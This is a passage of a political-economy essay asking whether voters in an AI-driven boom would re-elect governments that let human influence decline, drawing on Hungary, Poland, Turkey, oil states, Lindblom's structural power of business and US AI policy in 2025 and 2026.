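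Erdoğan won the presidential election of May 2023 with 52% in the second round, although annual inflation had peaked at 85% the previous autumn and was still around 40%. His win could still be consistent with economic voting, because the economy was growing and he raised the minimum wage by 55% in January, let more than two million people retire early and gave households free gas for a month. Even so, the AKP's vote in the parliamentary election fell from 43% to 36%.

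Erdoğan also had advantages unrelated to economic policy. State television gave him more than 32 hours of coverage in April 2023, compared with 32 minutes for his main opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Many religious and nationalist voters would have supported him whatever the state of the economy.

By the local elections of March 2024, inflation was close to 70% and the pre-election gifts had lost much of their value. The AKP came second in a nationwide vote for the first time since it was founded. Turkish voters evidently still cared about the economy. A year after the elections, the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival. A government that has removed enough checks can respond to a defeat by jailing the opponent who might win the next election.

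### Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won a parliamentary majority in 2015 with 37.6% of the vote. It took control of the Constitutional Tribunal and public television, and it introduced a monthly payment of 500 złoty (about €115) per child, at first mainly for second and later children. The economy grew by more than 4% a year on average, and PiS won 43.6% of the vote in 2019.

In October 2023 PiS fell to 35.4% of the vote and lost its majority. Inflation had reached 18% that February but had fallen to about 8% by the election. PiS had also angered many voters, particularly young women, when the tribunal it controlled banned most abortions in 2020. The captured court's ruling affected people's lives directly, so they could object to it without caring about judicial independence in the abstract.

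The three main opposition groups ran separately but together won 248 of the 460 seats, because Poland distributes seats roughly in proportion to votes. PiS remained the largest single party and would probably have stayed in power under Hungary's rules. Voters' ability to punish it therefore depended on the proportional system, a check that PiS had left in place.

In Hungary and Poland, the governing party gained votes when incomes were growing fast and lost them after prices surged. Governing parties throughout the developed world also lost vote share in 2024, and most of them had not weakened their courts, so the losses in Hungary and Poland are not good evidence that voters punished those parties for weakening theirs.

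### Leaders who last without growth

Studies of more countries give only indirect evidence on whether growth protects leaders who weaken checks. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900. Fifteen years after a populist took office, GDP per head was about 10% lower than in a comparable country without a populist leader. Yet populists stayed in office roughly twice as long as other leaders.

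If growth were the main thing keeping such leaders in power, they should have left office sooner. Weakened courts and media may protect them from voters who would otherwise remove them. Checks on government did decline on average under the leaders the study covers, but it counts leaders as populist if they set the people against a corrupt elite, and not every leader who does that weakens those checks.

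In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett examined 12 countries where elected leaders had weakened democracy. They found that economic failure often couldn't explain why voters had chosen those leaders. They attributed the backsliding more to ambitious politicians whom existing institutions failed to restrain.

The economy can still matter to voters once checks are weak. Daniel Treisman found in 2011 that the popularity of Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin in Russia closely followed what people thought of the economy. Putin happened to govern during an oil boom, and he used his popularity to take over television and end the election of regional governors. Prosperity seems to have helped him most early on, when he still needed public support to remove the checks that could have threatened him later.

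### Influence with nobody to blame for its loss

A government that presided over an AI boom could benefit in some of the ways Fidesz did. Incomes would rise rapidly, while the loss of influence would be gradual and technical. If people lived on payments from the state, many more people would depend on the government for their income, as the Hungarian villagers who needed work from the mayor did. The Hungarian case also suggests that support for such a government could disappear quickly if prices surged.

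Orbán took power from courts and journalists and kept it for himself. Opponents could name him and point to friends of his who had become rich. If people instead lost influence because thousands of companies and offices each handed some decisions to AI, there might be no one to vote out. The Tisza voters who only wanted a different government got one in April 2026. A new government in an AI boom could inherit the same companies and AI advisers, and people would have no more influence than before.

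Voters might direct their anger at the owners of AI companies. Seven in ten American voters in the 2026 midterms thought the economy favoured the wealthy, and an opposition party could campaign against a few very rich technology executives much as Magyar campaigned against Orbán's circle. But that anger could lead to higher taxes on AI profits while the companies and the state still needed people less and less.

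The loss would also be harder to reverse. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an activist group's account of Tisza's first 100 days in power, describes how quickly the new government set about reshaping the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media. The EU had frozen billions of euros because of the state of Hungarian democracy, and the new government set out to recover €16.4 billion, so voters in 2026 could choose stronger checks and more money at the same time. Voters who wanted to restore their influence in an AI boom might have to accept slower growth, and Hungary's experience doesn't show whether they would.

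Governments would also have different incentives if AI reduced human influence. Orbán gained power as the Hungarian courts lost it, so he had good reason to hide what was happening. But a minister who can no longer write or understand a law without an AI system has lost influence along with everyone else, and might be the first to warn voters.

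## Why governments would protect AI growth

Politicians can anticipate what voters will punish and act before an election. A minister who expects a law to slow the economy can drop it before anyone outside the department hears of it. Premise 4 depends on this kind of anticipation, because it holds that governments keep policies that reduce human influence because they fear losing votes if the boom ends. But governments might also protect AI growth because of rivalry with China or pressure from the industry, regardless of how they expect voters to react.

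### How investors can stop a law without trying

In his 1982 article "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that a government can order people to pay taxes or serve in the army, but in a market economy it can't order companies to build factories or hire workers, so it has to give them incentives. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like the idea, but no party would do it, because companies would lay people off or move their money abroad.

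For AI, the chain would run like this:

1. Companies pay for data centres and AI models because they expect a profit.
2. A proposed law, such as a limit on the decisions a company may hand to AI, reduces the profit they expect.
3. Each company decides for itself to build less, or to build somewhere else.
4. Growth slows, share prices fall and voters blame the government.
5. Ministers who foresee this never propose the law.

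Lindblom called the punishment automatic because companies impose it simply by protecting their own profits, without having to threaten anyone. This also makes the theory hard to test, since a law that ministers never propose leaves no record of a defeat.

According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, Lindblom expected governments to bargain with companies, because governments control policy and have a legitimacy that companies lack. Since voters seem to respond mainly to recent growth, a government might also be able to restrict AI soon after winning office and hope that investment recovers by the next campaign. An American president would have less time for that recovery, because the midterms come after only two years.

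### Companies that can leave and companies that can't

Businesses lose political battles quite often. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2017) notes that earlier researchers struggled to reconcile these losses with the state's supposed dependence on investors. He suggests that states and companies depend on each other, and that some companies have a much stronger position than others.

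The bank rescues of 2008 are a good example. Good Authority describes research by Culpepper and Raphael Reinke on why the American rescue was less generous to the banks than the British one. The US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, wanted every major bank to take state money, including those that didn't need it. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned him that they would declare his bank short of capital the next day. Wells Fargo depended on the American market and took the money. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part and threatened to go to court. It had plenty of depositors in other countries, so it could risk a dispute with British regulators.

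Washington has leverage over the big American AI companies because, like Wells Fargo and unlike HSBC, they depend heavily on their home country. Much of their money, staff and computing power is in the United States, and the government controls exports of the most advanced chips. Smaller places, such as individual American states, have less leverage. States compete with their neighbours for each new data centre, and more than thirty exempt data centres from sales tax to attract them. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the proposed AI law, but he took this back within days.

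Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, points out that the prospect of lost investment can stop a reform only if policymakers expect the loss. Business groups nearly always say that a tax will hurt investment, but governments don't always believe them. Companies with technical expertise, media access or friends in government are more likely to be believed, so lobbying can make ministers fear a loss they had not expected.

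Fairfield's main case is Chile, where business owners in the top 1% received over 22% of national income but paid an average tax rate of about 15%. For years, governments did little to change this. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 made inequality a political issue, and in 2014 President Bachelet proposed a large tax reform to pay for education. By then the protesters were no longer mobilising for the bill, and business won concessions on its core parts. The case suggests that voters and protesters can overcome the fear of lost investment, but must keep up the pressure until the law has passed.

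### A tax that leaves investment alone

Some policies that cost owners money don't reduce investment. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined the theory with a formal model and concluded that, with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

A tax on profits that lets companies deduct everything they invest shows how this is possible. Suppose the rate is 50%, and a company invests $100 million in a project that brings in $110 million. The deduction saves it $50 million in tax on its other profits, so the project costs it only $50 million. It later pays half of the $110 million in tax and keeps $55 million. It still makes 10% on its own money, because the state pays half the cost and takes half the proceeds.

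| | No tax | Tax in force | Tax expected but not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company ($ million) | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Proceeds it keeps ($ million) | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| Return | +10% | +10% | −45% |

The last column shows the problem with introducing the tax. A company that invests before the tax begins gets no deduction but still pays tax on the proceeds, so it will want to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein found the same thing in their model, where redistribution that does no harm once it is in force reduces investment while people are expecting it. If investors expected the opposition to win and introduce such a tax, they might hold back during the campaign, and the incumbent, who opposed the tax, would face voters in a weaker economy.

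Companies that can move are also harder to tax like this. A company with an unusually profitable AI model would rather earn its profits in a country that doesn't take half of them.

Still, the model suggests that a government could probably tax AI profits heavily without ending the boom. Preserving human influence would be harder. A law requiring people to make certain decisions would make AI less useful to the companies that buy it, and no tax deduction would make up for that. A government worried about growth would therefore find it easiest to tax AI companies, give the money to households and let companies replace people as they liked. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

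### Governments that live on AI profits

Governments need tax revenue as well as growth, and most of it comes from people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

largest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. The table shows the formula's results for the labour shares in the earlier example, where wages rise and then collapse, with ε set to 0.5.

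| Stage | Labour share | Most that taxes on work could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 67% | 50% of GDP |
| Middle | 42% | 35% of GDP |
| Late | 11% | 10% of GDP |

American governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP in tax. In the late stage they could not raise that much from work at any tax rate, and would have to tax AI companies or consumption. A party that wanted to slow AI would then have to explain how it would pay for schools and pensions.

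California already has a mild form of this problem. It relies heavily on income tax from rich residents. In November 2025, its legislature's budget advisers reported that enthusiasm for AI had pushed up share prices and therefore the state's tax revenue.

A state may have less reason to care what voters want once AI profits fund most of its spending. Political scientists call a state that lives on income from resources such as oil, rather than taxes on its citizens, a rentier state. A government that sells oil abroad doesn't need productive citizens to fund it, and people who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money. Such a government can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. They add that redistribution would give the state economic leverage over people who had lost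 their influence over it.

Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, and want governments to introduce a tax on AI use soon, while they still have a reason to. But they are wrong to list Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both states have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens, who live fairly comfortably and have very little say in government. They therefore illustrate relative disempowerment better than a poor oil state would.

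### Whether oil harms democracy

Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross has long argued that it does. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to the method behind such findings. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways, so comparing them can make the effect of some older difference look like the effect of oil. A country may also depend on oil because bad government has kept other industries from developing. So they looked at how each country changed over time, using data going back to 1800. In the 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions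 to it.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalyzed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find that oil has been a clear obstacle to democracy since about 1980. During the 1970s, many developing countries took over their oil industries, so profits that had gone to foreign companies then went to the government. Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion after using statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, though other researchers have found the post-1980 result fragile.

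Countries whose oil is running out provide a different test. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries after their oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in recent decades, so the comparison with the general trend is more informative. Fifteen years after the peak, the oil producers had gained an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and the larger producers about 20.

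On balance, the evidence favours Ross for the period since 1980, but most of it concerns authoritarian governments that survive longer than they otherwise would. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, and its voters removed two governments in a row during a boom. An established democracy that came to depend on AI profits for its revenue might keep holding elections for a long time.

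The change in the 1970s also matters for AI because oil seems to have strengthened governments only once they, rather than foreign companies, received the profits. AI profits currently belong to private companies, which can move them to low-tax countries. A state that failed to tax these profits would be short of money instead of becoming a rentier state, and it would probably depend on the companies more than ever.

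### Growth figures as an argument against regulation

Early in 2025 the American economy looked weak, and companies were distorting the figures by rushing to import goods before Trump's tariffs began, while investment in AI stood out. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis told The Spokesman-Review that these conditions probably made AI look more important to growth than it was, and that the idea was hard to dispel once people believed it.

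According to The Spokesman-Review, President Trump and his advisers took figures on AI's contribution to growth as proof of an economic renaissance that regulation must not impede. In November 2025 Trump wrote on social media that AI investment was helping to make the economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened it. A few days later David Sacks, his AI adviser, cited a report that AI accounted for half of GDP growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. A White House report in 2026 estimated that AI investment had raised GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025.

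Here a government openly states Lindblom's mechanism. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* describes a similar pattern in the Obama years, when companies that had stopped investing after the 2008 crash could win concessions in return for investing again. Once politicians had seen this happen, general warnings about low business confidence could be enough to give companies leverage, but in 2025 the White House issued the warnings itself.

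The same figures can support the opposite policy. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, took them as a sign that the economy was dangerously addicted to AI. Irwin and colleagues cite the 1.3% to argue for taxing AI.

How many votes a president would expect to lose by holding AI back depends on which estimate of AI's contribution to growth he believes. By Fair's equation, the president's party would lose about half a point of the vote without that contribution, using the Federal Reserve economists' estimate before subtracting imports, or a tenth of a point using their estimate after subtracting them. Neither loss would decide many elections. The party would lose far more votes in a recession or a collapse in share prices, the danger Sacks warned of, but that loss is much harder to estimate. A politician who wants to avoid regulation has good reason to quote the larger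 estimate, and one who has read only that estimate may sincerely believe that regulation would be ruinous.

### What Washington and the states did

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. His allies in Congress then tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed that ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In a December order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

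Trump held to this line as the midterms approached. In September 2026, Axios reported that he had rejected AI guardrails, saying that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, five weeks before the vote, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

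State governments moved toward regulating AI instead, though cautiously at first. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a lighter one, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. These laws give the public more information about what companies are doing, but they don't limit how fast companies can build. A government that wanted to respond to voters' worries without risking growth would probably write a law like these.

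California and Illinois enacted further AI laws in 2026. Illinois governor JB Pritzker was seeking re-election that November, so he evidently didn't expect regulation to lose him the votes he needed. California's example also counts against a simple version of the revenue argument, since few governments depend more on AI wealth or have regulated AI as much.

AI companies were divided. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. Three days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown wasn't necessary. The companies may also have had selfish reasons to support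 regulation, since one national law could replace dozens of state laws and be easier for large firms to follow than for small ones.

These appeals don't fit well with Lindblom's explanation that ministers avoid regulation because investors would dislike it. Some of the largest investors in AI were asking for regulation, and the president still refused. Perhaps he was listening to others, such as chip makers and shareholders, who had more to lose from a slowdown than the companies' public statements suggested.

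### Candidates who opposed data centres

Some politicians have already won elections by campaigning on the costs of the boom. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia, each with over 60% of the vote, after campaigning on rising bills and the demands of data centres. Democrats had not won a statewide election for a state office there since 2006. On the same day John McAuliff took a seat in Virginia's state legislature from a Republican after campaigning largely about data centres, of which Virginia has more than any other state.

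These results don't prove that opposing data centres wins votes. Few people voted in the Georgia election, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in Virginia that day. Both campaigns were also more about electricity bills and land than about human influence. But politicians noticed, and in January 2026 Trump said he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centres, and that technology companies would have to pay their own way.

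This suggests modifying premise 4. A government that fears voters may protect them from the boom's most visible costs while letting it continue. People would then have cheaper electricity but no more influence than before.

### Votes, China and lobbying

Federal policy in 2025 and 2026 fits the claim that governments protect AI growth, but it gives less support to the idea that they do so to win votes. The midterm polls showed that voters were worried about AI. Trump can't stand for president again, although he had reason to care about his party's majority in Congress. The 99 senators who voted against the ban on state AI laws can't have thought their re-election depended on shielding AI companies from regulation, though some were mainly defending their states' rights.

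Politicians would have regulated AI more if they had followed voters' worries, but they could believe that a recession would lose them more votes than those worries would. The statements by Trump and Sacks fit that belief, as does the accord of September 2026, which let the president show some concern about AI without slowing the companies down.

Fear of falling behind rival countries could explain some government support for AI that elections can't. The Chinese government faces no competitive elections, yet in 2025 it set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The European Union has had much less of an AI boom for voters to reward, but it postponed the main duties in its AI law to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to keep up to grow, because states that rely on people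 for defence and administration would be at a disadvantage against states that hand more of that work to AI.

But rivalry with China doesn't explain everything the US government did. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of its more powerful AI chips, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would probably not have allowed this. The decision makes more sense as a favour to a large company or a way to raise money.

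The AI industry has spent a great deal on political influence. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The backers would have had little reason to spend this money if politicians already believed that protecting AI would win them votes, so they evidently thought that politicians needed persuading, or needed protection from voters who disagreed.

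These motives reinforce each other. A president who fears losing to China can point to the growth figures, a lobbyist can cite both the rivalry with China and the growth, and voters who compare their economy with those of other countries might punish a government that fell behind. Public statements don't show which motive matters most, because politicians would much rather talk about national security than about donors or re-election.

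The Republicans' defeat in November 2026 may help to show why they protected AI growth. They lost heavily despite protecting the boom, while two other possible motives, the rivalry with China and the industry's money, remained much as before. If Republicans facing election in 2028 turn towards regulation, that would suggest they had been protecting AI growth mainly to win votes. If they keep protecting it, they either still expect it to win votes or have other reasons.

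## Whether re-election amounts to consent

If the four premises hold and a government wins re-election because AI has made people richer, it could say that the country agreed to its policies, including those that reduce human influence. But voters only chose between candidates, and may have had many reasons for their choice.

### Approval, claimed approval and entrenchment

An election can ratify a policy in three senses. Voters may approve of the policy. Politicians may claim that voters approved, whether or not they did. Or the result may make the policy harder to undo, which political scientists call entrenchment.

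A claim that voters approved of a change matters if other people act on it. Rebels in the governing party may give up, and officials may hesitate to obstruct a government that has just won. But a change can become entrenched even if voters never approved of it and nobody claims they did. Suppose a tax office with 10,000 inspectors begins handing its work to AI. By the end of the government's first term, 2,000 inspectors have left, and a new government could rehire them within a year. By the end of a second term, 9,000 have left, and nobody has trained a new inspector for eight years. People who re-elected the government because petrol was cheap have made the change much harder to reverse, even if they had never heard of it.

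Hungarians voted out the Socialists in 2010 after a term of falling pay. They gave Viktor Orbán the majority he needed to weaken the courts, although he had not campaigned on doing so.

Voters could re-elect a government under which people lose influence to AI, even if nobody approved of that loss. The government couldn't then cite its re-election as proof that people had consented.

### What an election can express

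*Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) describes two ways in which elections might make governments act for the people. On the mandate view, parties propose policies, voters choose a party, and the winner carries out its policies. On the accountability view, voters remove governments that have produced bad results, and governments behave well because they expect this.

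The mandate view fits an AI boom poorly. Much of the loss of influence would come from companies' decisions, which no party would put in its manifesto. No democracy legally compels politicians to keep their promises either, and courts in several countries have rejected citizens' lawsuits to enforce them. Przeworski and colleagues think this is justified because conditions change and voters want governments to be able to respond.

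The political scientist Robert Dahl criticized the idea of an electoral mandate in his 1990 article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate". When Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 with just under 51% of the vote, his running mate, George Bush, called the result a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things. Dahl objected that vote totals show how many people preferred a candidate but not why. Presidents had claimed mandates since Andrew Jackson in the 1830s, a century before reliable opinion surveys existed.

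Opponents of the AI industry can claim mandates too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that voters in the midterms appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech". In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question didn't cover what they wanted done, and voters in another poll were split on which party would handle AI better.

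William Riker went further in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, arguing that a group of voters may have no collective will for an election to express. Suppose 100 voters rank three AI policies as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | No limits | Moderate limits | A pause |
| 33 | Moderate limits | A pause | No limits |
| 33 | A pause | No limits | Moderate limits |

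The last group might think moderate limits would only protect the biggest companies from competition. Having no limits beats moderate limits by 67 votes to 33, and moderate limits beat a pause by the same margin. But a pause beats having no limits by 66 to 34. Whichever policy wins, about two-thirds of voters would have preferred one of the others. Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that such cycles are rare in practice and that most of Riker's historical examples are mistaken. Cycles also can't occur when there are only two options.

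Riker concluded that elections are useful mainly because they let people remove their rulers. That is close to the accountability view, which has its own weakness in a boom. In an example from Przeworski and colleagues, a government chooses between two policies, and only the government knows whether conditions are good or bad. In good conditions, the right policy gives voters 5 units of welfare and the wrong one gives them 3. In bad conditions, the right policy gives them 3 and the wrong one gives them 1. If voters insist on 5, a government in bad conditions will lose whatever it does, so it may as well serve itself. If they settle for 3, a government in good conditions can serve itself by choosing the wrong policy and still win.

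An AI boom would be an extreme case of good conditions. Przeworski and colleagues imagine a voter who demands that her income rise by at least 4% during the term. Four years of 6% growth would raise it by 26%, so almost any government would meet her standard, whatever else it had done. They also point out that a government could produce growth by felling every tree in the country. Voters would enjoy the money during the term and suffer the loss later.

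Fearon (1999) argues in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* that voters may also use elections to select capable and honest leaders. Selection can conflict with punishment, because each voter has only one vote. If voters drop a government whenever a challenger looks better, the government has less reason to behave well, since good behaviour no longer protects it. And if they re-elect a government because its leaders seem competent, they have expressed trust in those people but have not yet agreed to any particular policy.

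### Conditions for consent

A patient consents to an operation only if she knows what the surgeon will do and can refuse. Likewise, voters who re-elect a government consent to losing influence only if they know about the loss and have a real alternative.

An electorate also needs to be able to reverse its choice. A patient can consent to losing a leg because the leg is hers, but in an election 51% can decide for everyone. The other 49% have good reason to accept the result only because they may win next time.

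Most voters would probably not know enough about their loss of influence to consent to it. Kulveit and colleagues think that people overlook the influence they have through their work. Ignorance can also be sensible when each loss is small. Przeworski and colleagues give the example of the American sugar subsidy, which cost each person $5.75 a year and was worth $1.5 billion to the industry. Finding out about the subsidy would have cost a voter more than $5.75. The 61 senators who supported it had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political fund, compared with $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it. A rule that let companies hand one more kind of decision to AI might look similar to a voter, since it would matter little to her and a great deal to a few companies.

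Many voters would also get their political information from AI. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) warns that even weak political biases in a widely used AI system could shift the opinions of a large population. It reviews experiments in which messages written by GPT-3, an early language model, raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2% to 4%. Newer systems are much more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. AI could also help voters by explaining policies accurately and checking politicians' claims. But a voter who asked an AI system whether to restrict AI would be relying on a company with a direct interest in what she decides.

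Voters could probably still reverse their choice after one term by rehiring the tax inspectors, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human influence would eventually become "effectively irreversible".

### A majority that loses

Voters may lack a real alternative even when the parties disagree about AI, because each citizen has only one vote to cast for candidates who will decide many issues. Political scientists call this problem issue bundling. In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, Besley and Coate (2008) show that it can leave policy on a single issue far from what most people want.

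Suppose 60 voters out of 100 want limits on AI. One party supports limits, while the other opposes them and promises faster growth. Twenty-five of the 60 would each give up 5% of their income for limits but expect to be 8% better off under the growth party.

| Voters | View on limits | What matters most to them | Party they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | For | Limits on AI | Limits party |
| 25 | For | Income | Growth party |
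| 40 | Against | Either | Growth party |

The growth party wins by 65 votes to 35, although limits would win a separate vote by 60 to 40. Its 65 votes include 25 from people who favor limits, and it needs only 11 of those to win. Its leaders could call the result a landslide against limits, and no one could disprove this from the vote totals alone.

The 25 voters gave some consent, because they knew both parties' positions and preferred the growth party's whole programme, including its opposition to limits. But they would have preferred growth with limits, which neither party offered.

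Now suppose the losing party stops supporting limits so that it can compete for the 25. Its 35 loyal voters may object, but they have no better party to vote for. At the next election, both parties oppose the limits that 60% of voters want, and the result depends on other issues, such as taxes or hospitals.

Both parties can also end up opposing limits because of how they choose candidates. In Besley and Coate's model, the larger group within each party chooses its candidate. Suppose each party has 30 members, who oppose limits by 16 to 14, while the 40 independents favour limits by 32 to 8. Then 60 of the 100 voters favour limits, but opponents of limits choose both parties' candidates. The parties would have reason to court the independents only if independents cared enough about AI to switch their votes.

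In 2026, candidates from both major American parties campaigned on worries about AI, including job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A voter who shared those worries could still not know which party would act on them.

### A new government with the old policy

Voters may also vote out a government during an AI boom without changing AI policy. Suppose rents and food prices rise, the government loses, and its successor caps rents but leaves AI policy unchanged. The defeated ministers will conclude that they should have controlled prices. People keep losing influence at the same rate, and the change of government may reassure them that they are still in charge.

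Peru shows how little a change of government can alter policy. In the 1990 presidential election, the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa proposed drastic measures to end hyperinflation. Alberto Fujimori campaigned against them and won easily. Within two weeks of taking office he imposed measures at least as harsh, and petrol rose to about 30 times its former price. Inflation eventually came down, and in 1995 Peruvians re-elected him with 64% of the vote, three years after he had closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Przeworski and colleagues explain that voters may forgive a broken promise like this because they have little reason to punish a government that has made them better off.

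Voters could treat an AI policy the same way. They might reject it at one election, get it anyway and reward the government for it at the next. The second result would be better evidence of whether they approve, because they would have experienced the policy by then. But they would have experienced mainly its benefits if the loss of influence took longer to appear.

### What the new Congress has said about AI

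The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 meets on 3 January. Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026), although their House leaders have initially emphasised healthcare (ABC News, *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*, 2026). One bill would require companies to be able to shut their AI systems down. Another, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

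Senator Chris Van Hollen came closest to raising the question of human influence. He wrote that Congress must make sure the American people, not a few technology leaders, decide how AI is developed (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (IBTimes UK) reported that he promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days if he became majority leader. On 1 December Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader instead.

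Schumer's office has promised comprehensive legislation too. But Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that when he last led the Senate, he held nine forums on AI that were closed to the public and the press. The report that followed emphasised new funding and mentioned data centres once, and many bipartisan AI bills stalled. Schumer blamed the Republicans. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because the public never learned enough about the proposals to press for them.

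Existing policy will stay in place unless President Trump cooperates. The Democrats have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster (a way for the minority to block a vote) and far short of the two-thirds needed in both houses to override a veto. The law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the election leaves Trump's executive orders on AI in force, and that Congress can investigate and delay but probably can't enact a different policy without his signature. The Greek news site MyPortal reported that Trump said after the vote that he would veto the Democrats' bills for two years and a month. He can't run again, so voters can't punish him personally if he does.

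He has also suggested that he might compromise. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, he told CBS that he had nothing against guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. He didn't say which guardrails he would accept. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best odds to children's online safety and limits on chip exports, which both parties support.

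The Nasdaq share index fell by 5.5% on 5 November, two months before the new Congress was due to meet, partly because investors feared stricter regulation. It was the index's worst day since April 2025. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* reported that Trump told Americans their retirement savings had dropped because of the election result and blamed the Democrats. If the economy weakens in 2027, Democrats may worry that voters will blame their AI bills.

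The new Congress hasn't met, so it is too early to conclude that the turnover won't change policy. But most of the proposals deal with dangerous AI systems, legal liability and electricity bills. Even if all of these became law, companies would still need fewer people each year. Of the main proposals, the pause would do the most to slow this decline, but it seems among the least likely to pass.

### Voters who knowingly choose prosperity

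Voters might understand that they are losing influence and still choose prosperity, and they could have good reasons. One vote rarely changes the result of a national election, so a person who trades some political influence for a much higher income may lose very little that she could use. People already let central banks set interest rates and doctors choose their medicines. Someone whose child has an illness that AI might cure could reasonably value the cure above her say over the tax code. If experts overruled her because they thought they knew better, they would also reduce her influence, even if they meant to protect it.

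This reply works against anyone who assumes that voters must have been fooled. In experiments by Adserà and colleagues, about a quarter of people preferred a country without free elections to an otherwise identical one with them. Some people evidently don't value political influence much, and a majority could come to agree with them.

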